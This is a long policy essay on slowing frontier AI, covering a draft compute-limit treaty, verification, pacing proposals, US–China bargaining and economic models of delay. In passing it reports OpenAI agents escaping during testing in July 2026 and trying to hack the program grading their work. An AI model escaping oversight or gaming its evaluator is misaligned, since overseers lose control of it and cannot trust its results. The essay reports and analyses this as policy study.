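The treaty would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Members would ban any run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the developers used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

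The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models are public, so nobody could recall them. Under the treaty, people could keep using the models but could not train them further using more than 10^23 operations.

Within 120 days, treaty members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to tell whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. The proposal estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily complete a banned training run. Any factory that inspectors could not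 monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an executive council on which each has a veto. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator, and could then disrupt its programme by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They answer that the present race concentrates power even more, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

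### How a fixed limit leaks

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would therefore achieve what would have taken 3^t × 10^24 operations on the day the treaty took effect.

| Years after the start | What a run of 10^24 operations could match | Operations needed to match a run of 10^24 at the start | Time needed for that on 16 H100s |
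|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| **1** | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| **3** | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| **5** | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After five years, the limit would allow models with 243 times the effective compute it allowed at first. After a little over four years, developers could match the largest run permitted at the start with fewer than 10^22 operations, few enough that they would not have to report the run. The treaty's technical staff could lower the limits each year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. To give the same protection as at the start, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually the inspectors would have to police home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

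The threefold rate is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, from one method that it describes as quite unreliable. The five-year leak is a factor of 32 at 2-fold a year and 100,000 at 10-fold.

A freeze on the size of training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. If that is right, algorithms improved so quickly partly because companies kept building bigger models, and a limit on size would remove some of that benefit. The forecast of steady threefold progress under a freeze may then be too pessimistic, although the gains that work at small scale would continue.

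Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute because of this leak. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have no warning of another jump like that, and an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips. The treaty would therefore ban or monitor work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered computers and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

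### What inspectors could do now

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by how ready they were in July 2025. It found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or setting compute limits. Securing model weights against theft needed significant work. Chips that report their location or enforce rules on their own use did not yet have working prototypes. Most of the five plans for a halt that the paper examines depend on at least one measure in this least-ready group.

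A halt to the production of new AI chips is the easiest plan to verify, because rival states can readily check whether the factories are running. It would leave existing chips in place, so it would achieve less the longer governments wait.

The draft treaty would be harder to enforce because its limit is 16 chips. It says that a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find, that it is unclear whether inspectors could find one with 1,000, and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Enforcement would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informers, which work much better when a country's government wants to find the chips than when it is hiding them.

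One of the treaty's assumptions also quickly became outdated. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI systems as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. Inspectors could therefore focus on training and let companies use existing models freely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. Inspectors would now also have to monitor what models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder, and perhaps impossible once models became capable enough.

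A government cannot easily undo the training of a dangerous model. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, notes that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare to restrain AI before they are sure they want to.

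Even a well-monitored pause may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between the United States and China. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats in secret can more quickly reach the frontier at which AI development was frozen, so the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the results suggest that a pause needs either limits on new chips or monitoring that keeps improving.

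### From the pause letter to proposals for law

Technical tools can slow AI only if somebody with power wants to use them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

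The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* was more modest, asking only for the tools to slow AI. But more than 1,200 of its signatories worked at AI companies, so they were harder to dismiss as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, the companies that train the most capable models would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks already do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei was partly reacting to the escape of OpenAI's agents that July, and feared that within 6 to 12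 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Karpf says that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Earlier in the year, someone quoted in Scientific American predicted that Musk "would never slow down", and his favourable response does not yet disprove that.

At the end of September, six companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These may make development safer, but an audit doesn't slow a company down unless someone acts on the result. The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

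Amodei's November essay turns the September plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Under these principles, the government could block a model's training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. This rule is narrower than the 2023 pause because the company could keep training and selling models.

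### The objections at home

Some critics see self-interest in calls to slow AI. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown does benefit the leading company if it keeps competitors from catching up, and large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones.

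Other parts of the plan fit this charge less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the new rules. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

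Others think the plan would change too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results come from models by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. Still, these estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

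In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has adopted for itself, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls waiting periods promising, but would make them longer and also cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

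The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The United States and China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. This is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a general pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills meant to do that. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Parekh reports that Huang, whose company sells the chips, has been on the opposite side from Amodei all year.

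Under this approach, an American lead of several months allows a delay of at most several months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require a deal with China.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

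Proposals for going further differ on what China would get in return. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing has objected to those controls since 2022 as an attempt to hold back its development, and under his proposal it would have to accept limits on AI while the United States continued to deny it chips. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another if inspectors tracked them. That gives China a reason to join, but the authors count the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

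The two sides would also have to decide who moves first, the issue that divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946. Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if China insists on racing. A government that fears losing the race would want China's signature before pausing.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces and let each other's inspectors verify the cuts. The treaty shows that hostile governments can accept intrusive verification of weapons they care about. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and both sides' missiles posed much the same threat at the end of the talks as at the beginning. If the compute needed for a given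 AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would be almost 20,000 times smaller after nine years.

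## When delay lowers risk and when it raises it

Even a slowdown that everyone obeyed could make the world more dangerous, depending on what people did with the extra time and what else went wrong in the meantime. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of danger that delay affects differently. State risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up over time. For example, every year without a defence against large asteroids adds a small chance that one will hit. Step risk is the danger of going through a transition, such as creating the first superintelligent AI. It doesn't build up during a delay, and people can use the extra time to reduce it.

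### How long waiting pays

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of preparation cuts this risk by a tenth. Until someone builds it, other hazards have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing an equally bad catastrophe. A safe superintelligence would end those hazards.

The first year of delay lowers the step risk from 20 to 18 per cent, so it gains 2 percentage points at a cost of 0.5. After t years of delay, one more year lowers the step risk by

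0.02 × 0.9^t

Delay lowers the total risk until this gain falls to 0.005, which takes about 13 years. By then the step risk is 5 per cent, the other hazards have had a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe first, and the total risk is about 11 per cent instead of 20. After that, each further year of delay raises the total risk, and a delay of more than about 44 years is riskier than no delay.

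The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one number.

| Change to the example | How long delay pays |
|---|---|
| **None** | About 13 years |
| **Other hazards are 0.1 per cent a year** | About 28 years |
| **Other hazards are 1 per cent a year** | 6 to 7 years |
| **Other hazards are 2 per cent a year** | Not at all |
| **Step risk falls by only 2 per cent a year** | Not at all |
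| **Step risk halves every year** | About 4 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined existential risk from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) would lower this by about one percentage point. That yearly reduction is about 300 times the yearly risk from the other hazards, so if these were the only other hazards, humanity could reasonably wait for centuries.

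The risks from other new technologies weaken that conclusion. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8 per cent over this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly, the 8 per cent is roughly 0.08 per cent a year. At that rate, delay would lower overall risk for about 30 years in the illustrative example.

The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is much harder to estimate than the other hazards. McAleese's figure assumes steady progress on a problem that would take about 50 years to solve, and nobody has a good way to check it. The calculation also assumes a safe superintelligence would remove every other danger. If it removed only half the danger in the illustrative example, each year of waiting would add half as much risk, and delay would keep lowering the total risk for about 20 years.

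### Learning before it is too late to turn back

People might also want to go slowly because they don't know how dangerous a technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a single firm that irreversibly scales up a technology which may turn out to be good or bad. People learn about the dangers by doing, as the firm expands the technology's use, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to show at any scale. Learning by doing risks locking in something harmful, but waiting to learn more postpones the benefits.

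The firm is inclined to go too fast because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains than society does. But it may notice warning signs before the regulator, who doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm's goals are.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result in this situation. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given the evidence so far, and forbids the firm to go further. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes right up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it must expect to learn something that makes caution worthwhile even for a firm that underweights the harm, so society gains from the caution too. The regulator therefore only needs to prevent the firm from going too fast.

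When the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to replace. For example, a subsidy for reaching the cap would discourage the firm from stopping when it gets bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also mention that going slowly gives people time to write laws or develop remedies. They show that the result still holds if a bad technology can become good over time, provided that harm is no easier to repair at larger scales.

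The theorem does not establish what speed is safe. It also assumes that the firm can never break the limit and has no rivals, whereas AI companies have several rivals. As a guide to the form of a rule, though, it supports limits that tighten or loosen with the evidence over a fixed pause. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have some of this flexibility, because a government agency could lengthen it.

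In an earlier paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the case where people learn about a technology's risks only by waiting. In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because years without a disaster make one look less likely. They also found that a technology that raises growth more can deserve slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

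Irreversible harm favours waiting if the delay could reveal the danger in time. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it produces benefits worth 1 unit a year, and if it is harmful, adopting it does permanent damage worth 30 units. Waiting a year gives up 0.8 units of expected benefit, but it prevents 3 units of expected damage if there is an even chance that the year would reveal the danger in time. If the danger shows up only in use, waiting gives up the same 0.8 units and reveals nothing. A small trial would then be better than a complete halt, as long as the trial itself can't cause the disaster.

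### The argument that faster growth is safer

Waiting is dangerous if the present state of the world is dangerous, but these models treat it as safe apart from the benefits it postpones. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the common claim that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet secure. Aschenbrenner had argued in a 2020 paper that faster economic growth could shorten this period.

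His argument rests on how people's priorities change as they get richer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but an extra year of life remains valuable. Richer societies should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk first rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as people pay to control them. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* calls this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. Faster growth may raise the risk in any given year, but it gets society to the safer period sooner.

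Suppose a society faces an annual risk of 0.2 per cent until it is rich enough to protect itself. If that takes 100 years, its total risk is about 18 per cent. If it grows twice as fast and needs only 50 years, the total is about 10 per cent. Faster growth would be safer unless it more than doubled the annual risk.

There is some evidence that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites the rising share of research devoted to health and the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules. Scientists also respond quickly to emergencies. About one in twenty academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. But these were responses to dangers that people had already seen and survived, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe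 that killed everyone.

The argument is also much stronger for state risk than for step risk. If the danger comes from creating superintelligence rather than from the years before it arrives, developing it in half the time does not reduce the danger and halves the time to prepare.

The argument also concerns growth in general, so it does not justify speeding up every technology. A pause in one field is different from stagnation, since a country could halt the training of larger AI models for two years and still build better vaccines. 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that stagnation is safe only if existing technology poses no existential risk, and wrongly concludes that this demolishes much of the case for pausing.

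### Defenders' lead and the price of a year of science

Matt Clancy, an economist who wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes another way slowing science could raise risk. Large organisations, such as governments and drug companies, can afford new technologies years before a terrorist group can. Faster science could therefore widen the lead of large defenders over small attackers.

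In his simple model, the number of technological capabilities available to large organisations grows at a rate g each year, and small groups get each one T years later. A share s of capabilities is useful for defence and a share o for attack. If only small groups attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is

s(1 + g)^T / o

Faster growth (a larger g) raises this ratio, even if most discoveries help attackers. If s equals o and the lag is 20 years, defenders have about 1.5 times as many capabilities as attackers when growth is 2 per cent a year, and 1.8 times as many when it is 3 per cent. Pausing 2 per cent growth for one year would lower the ratio by about 2 per cent for the next 20 years, because attackers would still be catching up with older discoveries. The ratio would then recover.

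AI could shrink the lead by helping small groups use advanced methods. If it gave them a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations now have, the ratio would be

s / (o[x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T])

(The first x in the brackets appears as a 1 in Clancy's report, but the algebra gives x.) With 2 per cent growth and x equal to one half, the defenders' advantage drops from 1.5 to 1.2.

The model counts capabilities, but a single capability without a defence may be enough for a disaster. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises work by the research organisation RAND, says that attackers choose the time and place and can try again after failing, while defenders have to be ready everywhere. The defenders' only advantage on RAND's list is better access to tools and knowledge, and the summary warns that cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode it. Moulange concludes in *Defensive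 acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that technology that favours neither attack nor defence isn't enough, because attackers have the overall advantage. Clancy also leaves out states by assuming that only small groups attack, although the Soviet Union ran the largest known germ weapons programme.

Clancy also estimates that a one-year pause in all publicly funded science would lower people's incomes by about 0.25 per cent in every later year and set back progress in health by about seven months. Most of this loss would come late, because he assumes that a discovery takes 74 years on average to improve lives across the world.

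The pause would also delay the danger that worries him most, that small groups learn to engineer deadly viruses. He calculates that the pause would do more good than harm only if those viruses raised everyone's annual chance of dying by about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points. Covid-19 raised it by about 0.1 points in 2021. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risks imply much smaller increases, about 0.002 points based on forecasters with strong track records and about 0.04 based on biosecurity experts.

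The risk of extinction can reverse this result. The experts' answers imply an annual extinction risk from engineered viruses of about 0.023 per cent. At that level, pausing science is better for anyone who values humanity's long-term future at more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing, which seems a low threshold. The track-record forecasters' answers imply a risk about 140 times smaller, which raises the threshold to roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy leans towards the lower forecasts. He also suspects that scientists may already have published the dangerous knowledge, in which case a pause now would give up the benefits of science without reducing the risk.

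His estimates have little direct bearing on slowing AI. He models a halt to all science, and he considers only biological dangers, partly because companies do most AI research outside the academic system he studies. A pause limited to dangerous work would keep most of the benefits that society would lose in the halt he models.

### Lives lost to delay

AI might save many lives, so some people could die if it is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

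His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If building it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. That limit depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The comparison is also between building superintelligence now and never building it, which leaves out building it later and more safely.

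Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. In most cases the best delay is less than ten years, and when the initial risk is low it is often zero. Giving less weight to benefits in the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, and assuming that life would be much better after superintelligence shortens it.

His model of death makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He assumes that people have the same chance of dying every year, which is 2.5 per cent if life expectancy is 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because deaths are concentrated in old age. In the illustrative example at the start, even the first year of delay would do more harm than good if the annual loss were 2.5 per cent. At 0.8 per cent, delay would do more good than harm for about nine years.

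The larger dispute is over whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, for whom a long delay means dying before the benefits arrive. If future generations also count, getting the technology a century late is a small loss to them compared with never existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this wider view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In a reply to critics, he wrote that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, and called it one possible component of a more plausible view.

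In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He appeals to his own interests as well as those of future generations. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. If someone thinks the risk is high and that a few years of work could reduce it a lot, they have selfish reasons to want a delay too.

Delay also costs money. Clancy (2026), in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, estimates what the United States would gain if growth per person rose from 2 to 2.1 per cent for one year. Each American would earn about $90 more a year from then on, worth $765 billion nationally over 25 years, and would live about 1.8 days longer, worth another $479 billion. A slowdown that cut growth by 0.1 percentage points for one year would therefore cost about $1.2 trillion. But lowering every American's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage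 points would be worth more than $3 trillion, because an average American's remaining 40 or so years are worth more than $10 million at the low end of the official values Clancy uses.

### Overhang, and what happens when the careful stop first

A pause in training larger models might only store up progress. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, the first company to resume could make a sudden jump in capability. The unused stock of hardware or ideas is called an overhang. At the rates in *From AGI to ASI*, cheaper chips and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power a given budget buys by about 4.5 each year, so after a two-year pause the same money would buy about 20 times as much.

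An overhang does not usually make superintelligence arrive sooner, because at most it returns developers to where they would have been without the pause. But they would get there with less experience of the intermediate models, and so with fewer chances to discover problems while they were still small. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations build dangerous systems, including some too small to pay for a safety team.

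Governments could limit the problem by restricting chip production and some research as well as training runs, as MIRI's draft treaty would, and by ending a pause gradually, allowing only a modest increase in scale at a time. Companies with no new models to sell would probably invest less in chips, so the stockpile might grow more slowly than it would on present trends. None of this removes the overhang of ideas, which people can keep developing on paper or in small experiments.

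A pause can also raise the risk if only the more careful developers observe it. Suppose a careful company could build superintelligence now with a 20 per cent risk, while a careless rival is a year behind and would face a 30 per cent risk if it built one today. Both risks fall by a tenth each year. If only the careful company pauses for two years, the rival builds superintelligence first, after one year, and the risk rises to 27 per cent. If both pause for two years, the careful company can then go first, and the risk falls to about 16 per cent.

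This is a good argument against a careful company stopping for longer than its lead. It is a weaker argument against a rule that applies to every company, although a badly written rule could have the same effect. For instance, a law that covered only companies claiming to build superintelligence would restrain those open about their aims and miss competitors who described similar systems as ordinary software.

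### What the extra time is for

Amodei objected to the 2023 pause letter because he thought nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. His main example is OpenAI's agents, which escaped in July and also tried to hack the program grading their work. He believes that if a slowdown gained a year or two and developers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

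Safety research probably becomes more useful as models improve. McAleese similarly argued in 2022, before the pause letter, that researchers become more confident over time that they are studying the methods that will produce superintelligence. A six-month pause in 2023 might have delayed everything by six months without giving developers any more time with the models they now learn most from.

Researchers need time to study models, but governments also need time to train inspectors, track chips and negotiate treaties. Governments could have started on all of these in 2023. Their tasks depend less on how capable the models are than research does, and several are still unfinished. So Amodei's claim that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 is convincing for laboratory research but much less so for government.

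His reasoning could also always justify waiting another year before slowing down, because next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more. Amodei's answer is to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability, but then someone has to judge in advance where those levels are. Bostrom suggests that in many cases developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, since safety work may be most productive with the finished system available. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The OpenAI incident is a reason to doubt that such a late pause would be safe, because those agents escaped during testing.

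Developers could also respond to gains in safety by moving faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If better safety methods lead such developers to launch earlier, the total risk may not fall.

Amodei doesn't say how much he means by "greatly", but halving the risk in two years would mean cutting it by about 29 per cent a year, nearly three times the rate in the illustrative example. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year would lower a 50 per cent risk only to 48 per cent in two years. Even at 29 per cent a year, the two months that Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to gain would lower a 20 per cent risk only to about 19 per cent.

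## Advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones

Besides slowing a dangerous technology, governments and funders can speed up the development of protections against it, so that the protections arrive first. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg suggests that the Mohists of ancient China may have been the first to try this. They opposed wars of conquest and taught threatened cities how to withstand sieges, to make attacking them impractical.

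### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies get violated, at least when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. People have some power over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order, so Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors developed early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

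Such a policy depends on ranking the technologies correctly. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, because it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and a defence against them. He also reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Superintelligence now looks much closer than nanobots do, so it makes little sense to hurry superintelligence to guard against them.

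The Oxford biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Sandberg and Allan Dafoe, brought the idea to specialists in responsible innovation with a 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*. These specialists had mostly tried to improve one technology at a time. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the policy and cited low-emission energy as evidence that managing the timing of technologies can work.

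Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he says the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wants defences that work without anyone having to trust the people in charge, because a central authority can be the source of the danger. Bostrom, by contrast, listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. Buterin also opposes slowing technology in general, because he expects whoever cheats most to get ahead.

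Buterin, a leading advocate of accelerating defence, found the objection from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody has time to build all these defences, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. He responded with two proposals. The first is legal liability for harm done by AI, possibly extending to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week.

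Moulange observes that many governments turn to defensive acceleration because restricting AI is unpalatable or seems impossible. Markets may not supply enough protective technology, though. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes the larger problem as getting a liberal society's institutions, including its markets, to favour technologies that make people safer.

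### What the policy requires

In *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define four kinds of technology.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-increasing** | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Ozone-destroying chemicals |
| **Safety** | Changes a risky technology so that it does less harm | Locks on nuclear weapons |
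| **Defensive** | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines |
| **Substitute** | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Applying the policy requires foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Foresight has a poor reputation for good reason. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used his book in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with a virus altered to spread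 more easily, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, which makes it harder to sort AI research into safe and dangerous kinds.

Speeding up protective technologies is easier than delaying dangerous ones. Researchers welcome new money and resist cuts, and a protective project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each had an independent 15 per cent chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 per cent. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it benefits society, provided that the project really is protective and one funder can afford it. Delay usually needs agreement. According to the 2022 working paper, as quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, delay may be difficult unless a single actor, or a handful that coordinate,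 leads the field.

### What governments and companies have tried

These cases vary a good deal in how deliberately anyone changed the order.

| Case | Did the protection come first? | Deliberate reordering? |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes for CFCs** | No, decades later | Yes, but late |
| **Solar power** | No | Partly; at first mostly a subsidy for a useful technology |
| **Locks on nuclear weapons** | No, 17 years or more later | No; a safeguard added afterwards |
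| **Vaccine platforms** | The method did, the Covid vaccine did not | Partly |
| **Pathogen detection** | Sometimes | Mostly a subsidy for a useful technology |
| **Quantum-safe encryption** | The standards did | Yes |
| **AI for cyber defence** | Sometimes, by months | Yes, where defenders get access first |

#### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the wording of a 1977 American law compelled regulators to act even while the science was uncertain. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs and later phased them out. Within a decade, production and use had fallen by more than 80 per cent, according to *Induced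 innovation and international environmental agreements*, a summary of research by the economist Eugenie Dugoua.

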